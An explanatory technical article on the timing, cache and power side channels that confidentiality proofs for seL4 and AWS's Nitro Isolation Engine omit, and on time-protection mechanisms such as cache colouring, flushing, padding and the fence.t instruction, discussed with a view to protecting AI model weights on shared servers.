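# Timing, cache and power channels that confidentiality proofs leave out, and what this means for protecting AI model weights

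## What a noninterference proof says, and what its observer can see

A confidentiality proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a system does not reveal a secret. Such proofs commonly establish noninterference, which means that changing the secret never changes what a given observer sees. Researchers have proved versions of it for programming languages and for an operating-system kernel. Each proof covers only the observations included in its model, and most models leave out how long the system takes, what it leaves in the processor's cache and how much power it draws. An attacker who can measure any of these may learn something about the secret even if the proof is correct.

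The secret here is an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Anyone who copies them has the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large they can be. Its weights are public, but a secret model of the same size would sit in a server in the same way. According to AMD (2026), Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters occupy about 1.56 terabytes. Spread over eight GPUs (the accelerators that run a model's matrix arithmetic), they take up about 191 GiB of the 288 GiB of memory on each. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, describes the model as barely fitting into one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for each token of text, but different tokens can select different experts, so all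 of them have to stay in memory while the server answers queries.

The program that answers strangers' questions can therefore read all of the weights. Ordinary access control is little help here. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that access control restricts which programs may open a file, but not what they do with the contents afterwards. Protecting the weights requires a property about where information flows after a program has read it.

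### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from the machine's history would leave the second group's view unchanged. A function, *out*, defines that view by taking the machine's state and a user's name and returning that user's output, such as a screen display. They assumed that *out* captures everything the system gives its users. They added that users can presumably also get information from outside the system, which they did not try to describe.

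For a secret that sits in memory, a later form of the definition is easier to use. Take two runs of the same program with the same public input and different secrets. If the attacker cannot tell the runs apart, whichever two secrets we pick, the program satisfies noninterference. Write *x* for the public input, *w* and *w′* for any two values of the secret, *run* for everything that happens during an execution, and *obs* for the function that picks out what the attacker sees:

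```
for all x, w, w′:   obs(run(w, x)) = obs(run(w′, x))
```

The function *obs* represents the observer. The definition concerns pairs of runs, so watching one execution cannot confirm that a program satisfies it. Sabelfeld and Myers describe confidentiality as a property of the whole set of possible executions. A program violates the definition if even one pair of secrets produces observations that differ by one bit.

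A four-line program shows how much depends on the choice of *obs*:

```
r = x + 1
if w > 0:
    wait one second
print r
```

Given the input 4, the program prints 5 whatever the value of *w*. If *obs* returns only the printed text, noninterference holds, and the proof is short because *r* never depends on *w*. If *obs* also returns the elapsed time, noninterference fails, though the program is the same. The secrets 3 and −3 produce the same text, but their running times differ by about a second, so the observer learns the sign of *w*, which is one bit. The program would leak more if its second line compared *w* with *x* instead of with zero. Someone who can choose *x* could then halve the range of possible values with each query and find a sixteen-bit number in sixteen queries.

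The same reversal occurs in more abstract settings. The survey *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) reports that a system can satisfy noninterference in a model without clocks but violate it when the modeller adds timing constraints.

In the toy program, the pause is visible in the source code. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives examples in which whether a program leaks also depends on the processor. One of them multiplies a public input by a secret. Some processors finish early when a factor is zero, while others spend the same time on every multiplication. The program leaks on the first kind of processor and is safe on the second, although its source code and output are identical on both, so a proof that covers time has to include a description of the hardware.

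### Permitted release

Taken literally, the two-run definition rejects every useful AI service, because models with different weights give different answers and the customer is entitled to see them. The definition therefore has to allow for permitted release, meaning information that the policy lets out. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, still compares two runs, but only for pairs of secrets that agree on the released values. Its example is a program that publishes the average of a list of salaries, which passes because two lists with the same average produce the same output. A program that first overwrites every salary with that of one employee and then publishes the "average" fails, because lists that began with equal averages can now produce different outputs. For model weights, the comparison covers two sets of weights that give the same answers to the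 queries sent, and everything else that *obs* returns must then match too. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, describes the idea as assuming that the attacker already knows the released information and showing that the attacker learns nothing more. It also shows that if the released value fully determines the secret, even a program that prints the secret will pass, because no two different secrets agree on that value. The property therefore doesn't protect against someone who reconstructs the weights from the answers, which requires a separate defence, such as a limit on queries.

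### How a cache reveals memory accesses

The best-studied timing leaks come from caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in fixed-size blocks called lines. Reineke notes that a processor can read data from the cache in a few cycles, whereas reading from main memory may take hundreds. Caches are part of a processor's microarchitectural state, along with branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next) and similar devices. This state affects how fast a program runs but not the results it computes. The instruction set, which defines what each instruction computes, omits it.

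Space in a cache is limited, so bringing in a new line usually means discarding an old one. When two programs share a cache, the first program's memory accesses push out the second's lines, and the second can notice that its own reads have slowed down. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) explains that a fast read means the line is still in the cache from an earlier access, and a slow one means the first program's data have replaced it. The second program never reads the first's memory, and memory protection works as designed. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) adds that most caches restrict each address to a small group of slots, so the pattern of slow reads reveals part of the address the first program used.

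This kind of leak reveals an address, not the data stored there. But the address can reveal a secret if the program uses that secret to decide where to read, for instance to choose which entry of a table to look up. Reineke works through such a case on a machine with 32-byte cache lines. An observer can't distinguish two addresses within one line, so the lowest five bits of the secret stay hidden, but an attacker may be able to infer the rest. Some encryption programs use tables like this, and Ge and colleagues cite attacks that extracted encryption keys from a program running on a different core of the same processor.

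AI models can read from memory addresses that depend on secrets, too. In a model built like Kimi K3, a small routing component uses its own weights and the token to choose 16 experts for each token. The weights therefore influence which regions of memory the accelerator reads. Measurement is needed to determine whether anyone else on the machine can detect those reads.

### Storage and timing channels, side and covert channels

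A storage channel is a leak through values that one party writes and another can later read, without needing to measure time. Software that serves AI models has to guard against such leaks. For example, when vLLM transfers a request's working data between machines that use different block sizes, part of a block can remain unfilled. vLLM overwrites that part with zeros so that data left over from an earlier request does not leak.

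A timing channel is a leak through when events happen or how long they take. Heiser and colleagues distinguish attackers who time their own progress, as in the cache example, from attackers who time the victim's visible actions. Those actions often include sending messages that the attacker is allowed to receive, and their timing can still leak secrets. For example, an encryption component may publish encrypted text freely, but if its running time depends on the key, the moment of publication carries information that the text does not. Similarly, an AI server's policy permits the attacker to receive an answer, but the attacker can also observe the delay before it. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020) gives a formal definition in which the attacker sees a timestamp on every event and the timing of an ordinary permitted release must convey nothing.

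The distinction between storage and timing channels matters in practice because proof methods have handled storage far better than time. The confidentiality proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, rules out storage channels through the state that the kernel handles, but it does not model time. However, Heiser and colleagues, following work by Wray in 1991, hold that the two kinds of channel differ in how an attacker exploits them, not in what they are. The contents of a cache, for example, are state that one program changes and another detects, and only the detection requires a clock. A model that represents the cache as state can therefore treat this leak much like a storage channel.

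Channels also differ in whether the sender means to leak. In a side channel, an innocent program leaks through its normal operation, while in a covert channel a colluding program inside the protected domain leaks on purpose. (The 2003 survey by Sabelfeld and Myers uses "covert channel" differently, for any leak through a mechanism whose main purpose isn't to transfer information.) Ge and colleagues treat the covert case as the worst case for bandwidth, because the sender can make its activity easy for the receiver to read, whereas a side-channel attacker has to synchronise with an unwitting victim and filter out noise.

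A channel's speed matters when the secret is as large as a set of weights. A file of 1.56 terabytes contains about 12.5 trillion bits, so a channel that continuously carried a million bits per second would take about 145 days to move it. The same channel would take less than a millisecond to leak a 256-bit encryption key that protects the stored copy of the file. Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, so a failed proof does not by itself measure danger or distinguish either of these leaks from the other, or from the single bit that the toy program leaks.

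### Three kinds of attacker

The literature on hardware leaks commonly sorts attackers by what they can measure, and Reineke summarises three types. A time-based attacker measures how long a whole program takes. Heiser and colleagues note that some such leaks may be exploitable between continents. For an AI service, this attacker could be any customer who can time its responses. An access-based attacker runs code on the same hardware as the victim and times its own memory accesses, as another tenant of a cloud server might. A trace-based attacker follows the victim's execution continuously and may see, for example, the cycles in which instructions complete.

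Small changes to the toy program show how the three observers differ. Suppose both branches take exactly one second, but one reads from table A and the other from table B. The customer with a clock now learns nothing, but a tenant who shares the cache may still learn the sign of *w*. Suppose instead that both branches read the same data and perform the same two steps, one slow and one fast, in opposite orders. The total time is again equal and the cache may end up in the same state, but an attacker who watches every cycle can tell which step came first.

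Reineke models an attacker as a function from the complete state of the hardware in one cycle to an observation. A run then produces a sequence of observations, and noninterference requires that any two runs that differ only in private data produce the same sequence. This is the earlier definition with a much more detailed *obs*. The added detail makes the theorem stronger, because a proof against one attacker also covers any attacker whose observations can be calculated from the first attacker's. The total running time can be calculated from a cycle-by-cycle record, so a proof against an attacker with that record also covers the customer with a clock, but not vice versa. The tenant on shared hardware can act as well as watch. Filling the cache before the victim runs changes the victim's timing, so a proof has to hold for every state in which the tenant could leave the shared hardware.

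An observer model that includes every clock cycle may still omit power. Heiser and colleagues place power draw, temperature, sound and electromagnetic emissions outside the scope of their work. Sabelfeld and Myers list power among the channels that matter only if the attacker can measure them, and give the smart card as the obvious example because it draws its power from an untrusted terminal. A program that is secure on an abstract computer with no power supply can still be part of an insecure system when it runs on a real computer.

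## What existing confidentiality proofs leave out

Two of the largest confidentiality proofs cover software that separates programs on a shared computer. One is for the seL4 kernel, and the other is for a component that separates customers' virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The seL4 developers say that their proof does not cover timing. Amazon's descriptions of its proof do not mention timing, but the details they give suggest that the proof's model of the system has no clock.

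### The seL4 theorem

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a chosen information-flow policy. The policy sorts the programs on a machine into security domains and lists which domains may send information to which others. The theorem assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious, that all of these programs cooperate, and that they know everything about the system except the contents of other domains. It therefore covers both covert channels and side channels, but only those that are storage channels.

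The proof compares two possible states of the machine, *s* and *t*, and follows both for one step. For every domain *p*, Murray and colleagues showed:

```
if    s and t agree on everything p can learn about directly,
and   s and t agree on the scheduler's data,
and   s and t agree on what the running domain can learn about
      (needed only if that domain may send to p),
then  one step later, s and t still agree on everything p can learn about
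```

Suppose one domain holds a model's weights and the policy forbids it to send anything to *p*. While that domain runs, the third condition no longer applies, so *p*'s data must end up the same whatever the weights are. Repeating the argument covers runs of any length. Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel, then extended the result to the C code by refinement, a proof that the code shows only behaviours the specification allows. Refinement does not preserve every form of noninterference, so they had to choose one that it does.

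Attempting the proof exposed leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a domain that deleted its reference might discover whether another domain still held one. The theorem now requires a spare copy of every reference that crosses a domain boundary, stored where no domain can reach it. Device interrupts could also carry information between domains, so the theorem requires the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's.

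Another of the theorem's assumptions, that no device reads or writes memory directly, matters more for AI servers because GPUs normally fetch data from the host computer this way. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project's current list of assumptions, allows such devices if they do not misbehave. It adds that, in practice, someone has to verify the device's driver before the proof applies.

The theorem does include a coarse form of time, called logical time. The model contains an endless list whose entries record whether a timer interrupt has arrived, and the kernel's position in the list serves as a clock that every domain may read. One step of the model covers everything a domain does between two timer ticks, and a fixed schedule sets how many ticks each domain gets. A domain that fills the cache and one that sits idle therefore finish the step at the same logical time.

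Murray and colleagues write that "fine-grained timing behaviour of the hardware is not covered" by the model, so the proof doesn't cover it either. They name several timing channels that certainly existed in the kernel they verified. Domains shared caches and devices. A domain could also overrun its turn, because the kernel ignores interrupts during most of a system call (a program's request to the kernel). If a domain makes such a call just before its time is up, the next domain starts slightly late. A program with a precise clock could measure the delay, but logical time is the same with or without it. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought engineers could narrow such channels on commodity hardware but not close them completely. Researchers working on time protection have since tried to overturn that view.

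The exclusion still applies. The project's list of assumptions includes one, specific to confidentiality, that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." They explain that the proof remains valid, but its conclusion holds only for channels visible in the model. In practice, it covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

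The 2013 result applied to older, 32-bit Arm processors. The verification company Proofcraft has since completed a confidentiality proof for the 64-bit Arm architecture, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. That proof rests on the same list of assumptions, so it doesn't cover timing either. The seL4 project notes in an overview of its proofs that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's security domains, not between arbitrary threads. The theorem would therefore not protect a model server from a stranger's program in the same domain. The project also lists the multicore version of the kernel as unverified, and the servers that run large models have many cores.

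### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although several may run on one server. They are managed by software called a hypervisor. On servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, a small program beneath the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, keeps the virtual machines separate. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that this program controls the translation tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The hypervisor must send a request to the engine before it can access a customer's data.

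When AWS announced the engine in December 2025, its models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that the seL4 team also used. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 330,000. The proofs cover power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines, and part of the handling of memory faults. They do not yet cover the management of PCI devices. GPUs usually connect to a server through PCI, so the proofs leave out the route that weights would take to an accelerator.

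Mulligan describes the confidentiality property as a form of noninterference that holds "up-to permitted flows" of information out of a virtual machine, so it has the same kind of exception for permitted release as the salary example in the previous section. *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, from Amazon Science, illustrates the property with two small machines, each with one public and one private register, and an observer who sees only the public registers. This observer would not notice a pause that depended on the private value, and neither would an observer who read only the printed text of the earlier toy program.

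The observer in the real proof can see more than one register. Chong and colleagues call the observer's definition "expansive" and say the observer monitors the system's actions. The abstract of the engine developers' PLDI 2026 tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes secrecy as relative to "a definition of an observer". Neither text states whether that observer can measure time.

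Two details suggest that the proof for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine does not cover timing. Amazon Science explains that the specification treats each operation, such as a request to the engine, as a single indivisible step. Such a step has a state before and after it, but no duration unless someone adds one. The article *Isabelle/HOL*, by a member of the project, adds that the verification rests on a specification of the Graviton5's architecture. In processor design, "architecture" normally means what instructions compute, which excludes caches and timing. This evidence is indirect, since AWS could have added a clock to the model. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and of the hardware among the proof's assumptions and refers readers to a white paper for details. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, and they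 could settle the question by reading the definition of the observer.

### Keeping customers off the same hardware

AWS treats side channels as a separate problem and deals with them mainly by limiting what customers share. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* sets out the rules for EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual machines. AWS (2024) published the white paper containing these rules before it announced the Isolation Engine.

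Most virtual machines on EC2 have processor cores to themselves for as long as they run, so their customers never share the small level 1 and level 2 caches, which usually belong to a single core. The exception is A1, an older machine type in which several cores share a level 2 cache. Cheaper "burstable" virtual machines can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the core's microarchitectural state each time it switches between them.

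The last-level cache is larger and serves several cores. AWS states that some sizes of virtual machine can share lines in it, though not simultaneously. Customers can work out from the processor's layout whether theirs does. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a virtual machine half the size of the largest does not share this cache with any other. Sharing matters because, as the previous section described, attackers have extracted encryption keys from a program running on a different core. AWS gives no rule in the same document for memory bandwidth, which programs on separate cores can also compete for.

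A company with secret weights could rent a dedicated server, which would prevent an attacker from renting a virtual machine on the same hardware. It would not stop a user from timing the model's answers, or a malicious program among the company's own software from signalling to another.

AWS protects against power side channels by preventing tenants from measuring the processor's power draw. The company states in a security bulletin, *Recent Software-based Power Side-Channel Security Research* (2023), that EC2 does not give virtual machines access to the processor's power-measurement interfaces. The power draw may still depend on secret data, but tenants cannot read it through these interfaces.

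All of these are engineering commitments, and AWS does not connect them to the theorem in its accounts of the proof. A proof could include one as an explicit assumption, such as "no two customers use the same core's caches", and an auditor could then check whether the servers satisfy it.

### Why the models have no clock

A proof about software needs a mathematical model of the machine that runs it, and researchers usually base that model on the instruction set. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examine one such model of a 32-bit Arm architecture, which other researchers had used to prove that one process cannot leak information to another. The model, about 7,000 lines long, records how each instruction available to ordinary programs affects registers, memory and some other state, but not how long the instruction takes. The proof therefore assumes that the attacker cannot measure time,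 which readers have to infer from what the model omits.

Instruction sets don't specify how long instructions take, so that manufacturers can build both cheap processors and fast ones that run the same programs. To calculate an instruction's duration, a researcher would need the detailed design of the caches, branch predictors and everything else that affects its speed, which manufacturers generally keep secret. An upper limit is easier to calculate, and researchers have done so for seL4's execution time. But noninterference requires two runs to take the same time, and an upper limit can't establish this because both runs can stay under it and still take different times.

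The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska made a similar complaint about chipsets in *On Formally Verified Microkernels (and on attacking them)* (2010). A chipset, which connects the processor to memory and devices, can have hundreds of configuration registers, and she doubted that even Intel had a formal model of its own chipsets. A commenter replied that manufacturers do have one, the hardware description they produce the chip from, but conceded that it is hard to do anything with. Rutkowska also suspected that researchers would still be modelling one generation of hardware when the next few arrived.

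A proof can also mislead if its hardware model is incomplete. Murray and van Oorschot describe a program that checks whether an index lies inside an array before reading from it. In a simple model of the cache, one can prove that the program affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables and the array can occupy. The Spectre attack showed in January 2018 that this is false on many real processors, which may read before the check finishes and so bring data from outside the array into the cache. A better model would include this speculative execution, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that other features might still need to be added.

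### What a proof with a known gap is worth

Some researchers worry that people hear "proved secure" and assume that no attack can succeed. Murray and van Oorschot found that in February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why its proofs do not guarantee this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to lecture on it.

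A proof can also require restrictions that do not improve security. Users of seL4's confidentiality theorem have to give up device interrupts, even if another of the theorem's assumptions turns out to be false. Murray and van Oorschot add that a change made for the sake of a proof can open a leak that the proof does not cover. For example, the scheduler that the seL4 team added to rule out storage channels may have introduced new timing channels.

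Rutkowska's objection concerns the phrase "we trust the hardware", which readers may take to exclude only physical attacks. She described an attack made entirely over a network, using flaws in a network card and in Intel's boot protection, that would defeat a verified kernel as easily as an unverified one. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, replied in the comments, before the 2013 theorem, that his team had never claimed to prove security, only that the kernel does what its specification says. He added that the verified version was meant for embedded devices whose builders control all the hardware, and agreed with most of Rutkowska's points. Timing channels make the phrase even more misleading, because a cache can leak addresses while working as designed.

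Defenders of these proofs answer that evaluators do not have to search the verified code for the kinds of leak that the theorem rules out, so they can put all their effort into checking its assumptions. The seL4 project's record supports this. Its developers report no functional defects since 2009 in about 10,000 lines of verified code, but they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. That record is only indirect evidence about confidentiality, because it concerns whether the kernel computes the right results.

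In their 2013 paper, Murray and colleagues warned that a processor might contain registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears, and that information could pass between domains through them. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor for which the team had verified the kernel. It involved processor state that helps programs coordinate their access to memory. The theorem was supposed to exclude storage channels like this one, but the hardware model left out that state. The team later used a proof about the whole instruction set to look for other gaps of this type.

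For model weights, the defenders have the stronger argument. If a mistake in the translation tables exposed the memory that holds the weights, an attacker could copy them at close to memory speed, without a clock or repeated measurements. Ruling out such mistakes is very valuable even if slower channels remain. However, the argument depends on users knowing which channels remain. The seL4 project tells them. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states "No unauthorized information flow between VMs" on a slide about the Isolation Engine, without mentioning an observer, and a later slide lists model weights among the things that AI services must not expose to operators. A customer could reasonably conclude that the proof covers timing. AWS could prevent this by stating on the same slide whether the observer has a clock.

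## Time protection on seL4: partition, flush and pad

Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms that prevent one security domain from affecting how fast another runs. Ge and colleagues proposed it as a counterpart to memory protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4, separate from the verified kernel described in the previous section. It applies to every program without needing the program's cooperation, so it can also confine one that is trying to leak. It requires that domains never share hardware whose state affects timing. The operating system either divides such hardware between domains or resets it before switching domains.

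### One switch between two domains

Suppose a domain holding a model's weights and a domain belonging to a stranger take turns on one processor core. The policy forbids communication between them, but one of the programs that handle the weights is malicious and is trying to signal to the stranger.

Some of the protection is in place before either domain runs. The large caches outside the core take too long to empty at every switch, so the operating system divides them by page colouring. It hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB each. The cache uses a few bits of an address to choose the set, or small group of slots, that can hold a line, and some of these bits are also part of the page's number. All the lines of a page therefore go to one region of the cache, and pages that share a region have the same colour. The number of colours is:

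```
colours = cache size / (slots per set × page size)
```

The Arm processor that Ge and colleagues used has a 1 MiB level 2 (L2) cache with 16 slots per set, so this gives 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours. If two domains receive pages of different colours, neither can push the other's lines out of the cache, even when they run at the same time on different cores. Ge and colleagues tested colouring on an x86 processor against a known attack. While the encryption program GnuPG decrypts a file on one core, a program on another core monitors the cache and works out the private key from the timing of GnuPG's cache activity. With colouring, the attacking program could no longer detect any of that activity.

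Colouring prevents domains from sharing any pages, even a read-only copy of the same library. Sison (2026) adds in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the cache's design limits the number of colours and makes them all the same size, which leads to poor use of memory. On the Arm processor, each colour comes with a sixteenth of the memory, so a domain that needs most of the memory must also take most of the cache.

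Even when the programs' memory is coloured, both domains still call the same kernel, whose code also occupies cache lines. Ge and colleagues had a sender choose between three system calls and doing nothing, while a receiver on the same core measured the effect on the cache. The channel leaked 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or about 395 bits per second, although the two programs shared no colours. Time protection therefore gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, including the code, stack and almost all global data, in memory of that domain's colours. With separate copies, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits.

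When a timer interrupt ends a domain's turn, the kernel goes through the following steps:

1. It turns off the old domain's device interrupts and later turns on the new domain's. Otherwise, the malicious program could arrange for a device to interrupt the stranger's turn, and the stranger could read a message from the moment of the interruption.
2. It changes to the new domain's copy of the kernel, so that system calls leave traces only in that domain's part of the cache.
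3. It flushes the state inside the core. This includes the small level 1 (L1) caches, the branch predictors and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations of memory addresses. Without the flush, the stranger could detect which entries the old domain had replaced.
4. It reads the few data that all the kernel copies still share, such as the scheduler's queues, to bring them into the cache whatever the old domain did. Otherwise, the kernel might return to the new domain more slowly after some turns than after others.
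5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt. Flushing takes longer if the old domain has changed more data, because the processor has to write the changes back to memory. Without this padding, the malicious program could signal by delaying the start of the stranger's turn.
6. It sets the timer again and lets the new domain run.

The third step is necessary because colouring does not work inside the core. The x86 processor in the tests has a 32 KiB L1 data cache with eight slots per set, so by the formula the cache has only one colour. The first step allows device interrupts, which the 2013 confidentiality theorem does not, but only during the turn of the domain they belong to.

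### Measuring the remaining leaks

Ge and colleagues tested these mechanisms on an Intel Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex-A9. In each test, a sender encoded a random value in its use of the hardware, for example by touching that number of cache sets, and a receiver timed its own accesses. They then estimated the mutual information between the values and the timings, which is the average number of bits an ideal observer would learn about the value from one timing. Most results with protection are small, so the paper gives them in millibits, or thousandths of a bit.

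Random noise makes such an estimate positive even when nothing leaks. To see how large it could become by chance, the researchers shuffled the timings among the values, repeated the estimate 100 times and calculated a 95% limit, the noise floor. They count an estimate above the floor as a leak, unless it is below about one millibit, which they treat as negligible. An estimate at or below the floor means that the data contain no evidence of a leak but, as they point out, no amount of sampling can prove that there is none.

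The table shows some of the results, in millibits per round, with the noise floor in brackets. The branch target buffer is a branch predictor that stores the destinations of earlier jumps.

| Shared hardware | No defence | Time protection |
|---|---|---|
| x86, L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) |
| x86, L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) |
| x86, TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) |
| x86, L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) |
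| Arm, L1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Arm, branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Arm, L2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The large leak that remained was in the x86 processor's L2 cache, even though the kernel had coloured it. Ge and colleagues suspect the data prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a program will need and fetches them early. Switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still slightly above the floor of 4.1. If the two domains alternated every millisecond, a leak of 50.5 millibits per round would carry about 25 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about ten seconds, but the 1.56 terabytes of weights in the first section's example would take nearly 16,000 years. A sender with a better code than the simple one in these tests could go faster, but it would have to be enormously faster to threaten the weights.

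The Arm results are less conclusive than they look. With time protection, the noise floor for the branch target buffer was 73.5 millibits, about ten times the original leak. That test could not have detected the original leak, so it provides little evidence about whether the flush removed it.

Padding and separating interrupts also worked. On Arm, the length of the receiver's turn varied with the time the kernel took to flush the caches, which leaked 1,400 millibits per round. With padding, the estimate fell to 16.3 millibits, below the floor of 24.6. In the interrupt test, the receiver's uninterrupted running time varied by several milliseconds when the sender was signalling, but stayed at 10 milliseconds once each domain had its own interrupts.

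Time protection had a modest effect on performance. Before padding, a protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either processor, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, compared with less than two microseconds without protection. Emptying all the caches instead took 271 microseconds on x86 and 414 on Arm. Limiting a program to half of the cache slowed most of the Splash-2 benchmarks, a set of parallel computing tasks, by less than 2% on x86 and less than 1% on Arm, although one slowed by 6.5% on Arm. Ge and colleagues also ran four benchmarks with half of the cache and full protection while an attacker on the same core kept probing the caches. The benchmarks ran between 5.5% slower and 2% faster than on an unprotected system under the same attack. Some ran faster because colouring also stopped the attacker from pushing their data out of the cache.

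The main obstacle was that manufacturers do not provide the instructions that time protection needs. The x86 processor had an instruction for emptying every cache but none for emptying only the L1 caches. The kernel instead had to fill the L1 caches with its own data and code, which relies on guesses about an undocumented rule for replacing cache lines. This took about 26 microseconds, and Ge and colleagues estimate that proper flush instructions would take well under one microsecond. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors in this line of research had no way to flush many components inside the core, and in some cases no way to switch them off. On such processors, the operating system cannot close every channel.

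### An instruction that resets the core

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers could add the missing command themselves. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes fence.t, an instruction that resets the core's microarchitectural state and finishes at a fixed time after the timer interrupt, so it both flushes and pads. The researchers built it into CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core, and tested it on a programmable chip running the experimental seL4.

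Working out what the instruction should reset took three attempts. The first version flushed the caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors. It reduced the leak through the L1 data cache from 1,629 millibits to 10.7, still above the noise floor of 1.6. The speed of a memory access also depended on smaller components, such as the pseudo-random number generator that selects which cache line to replace and the circuits that set the order of memory requests.

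The second version also cleared these components, but some runs showed a leak of 248 millibits, depending on the hardware's starting state. The reset signal could reach different parts of the core in different clock cycles, so a part that still held old information could pass it to a part that the signal had already cleared.

For the third version, Wistoff and colleagues cleared everything in the core except the state that programs rely on for correct results, such as register contents, rather than listing what to clear. The estimate for the L1 data cache was then 21.9 millibits, below its floor of 27.8. Across all five on-core components they tested, in two versions of the processor, no estimate was more than 0.1 millibits above its floor.

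The same experiments show that a reset without padding can increase the leak. With no defence, a sender could use the length of the switch to leak 1,298 millibits per round. Adding the reset alone raised this to 7,257 millibits, close to the test's maximum of 8,000, because the core must write changed data back to memory line by line before clearing the cache. With padding as well, the estimate fell to 1.4 millibits, below the floor of 1.6.

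Wistoff and colleagues put the extra chip area for fence.t at 0.4%. The instruction adds at most about 21,000 clock cycles to a switch, most of them for writing back the L1 data cache. On a 1 GHz processor that switches every millisecond, this would take about 2.1% of the time. A defence that used only existing instructions took about 41,000 cycles per switch and still leaked 1,165 millibits, down from 1,629. According to the research group of Ge and colleagues, a RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the standard. The research group has also published a version for faster cores that execute instructions out of order.

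Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, moved time protection to CVA6 as the basis for a formal proof. To fit it to seL4's existing proofs, they replaced copying the kernel on request with setting up one kernel per domain at startup. They then tested whether this change had reopened the leak through the kernel's code. The sender either made a particular system call or did nothing, and the receiver timed the same call. With a shared kernel, they measured 9.6 millibits over 100,000 samples, against a noise floor of 0.1. With separate kernels, they measured 0.1 millibits, equal to the noise floor. Ge and colleagues found a much larger shared-kernel leak on x86, 790 millibits, but the two tests used different processors and signals, so the results can't be used to compare how much the designs leak.

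Work on the proof also exposed a flaw in the fourth step of the switch, where the kernel reads its shared data into the cache. Buckley and colleagues found that this does not leave the cache in a predictable state, because whether a line stays there depends on the cache's replacement rule, which manufacturers rarely publish. They concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes can solve this. They prefer to reduce the shared data to scheduling information that the kernel uses only during a switch and always in the same order. *A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025) describes another solution for Cheshire, a small computer with the same core. On Cheshire, the kernel keeps its remaining shared data in a reserved piece of on-chip memory that the cache never handles.

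### When one domain may send to another

We have assumed so far that the two domains cannot communicate at all, which would make a model server useless. The policy could instead let a front-end domain pass queries to the domain with the weights, but let nothing flow back by the same route. The front end would then be the writer and the domain with the weights would be the reader.

Ordinary shared memory breaks this policy, even if the reader cannot write to it. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that the reader's accesses push lines out of the part of the cache the two domains share. When the writer next uses that part, some of its accesses are slow, and it can infer which memory the reader accessed. A malicious program in the reader's domain can therefore send a message by choosing what to read.

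Notifications, which seL4 programs use to wake one another, have a similar problem. Sending one takes longer if a program in the other domain is waiting for it, because the kernel must then wake that program. In Sethu's test, an ordinary notification revealed with almost no errors whether the other program was waiting, a leak of one full bit per round. Padding the call to a constant length would not be enough because, as Buckley and colleagues had pointed out, the kernel also uses different lines of the on-core caches in the two cases, and the sender can detect this during the rest of its turn.

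Sethu solved this by separating sending from delivery. The sender's call only records the signal, in constant time, and the kernel delivers it at the next switch between domains. The leak fell to 0.1 millibits, below the noise floor of 0.2 millibits. Delivery adds at most about 2,800 cycles to a part of the switch that otherwise takes about 4,800. Sethu also tested whether the sender's domain could leak anything besides the signal itself and found no leak. However, that test relied on a fragile workaround for a separate channel through the scheduler's data, and Sethu says the test needs to be repeated once that channel is properly fixed.

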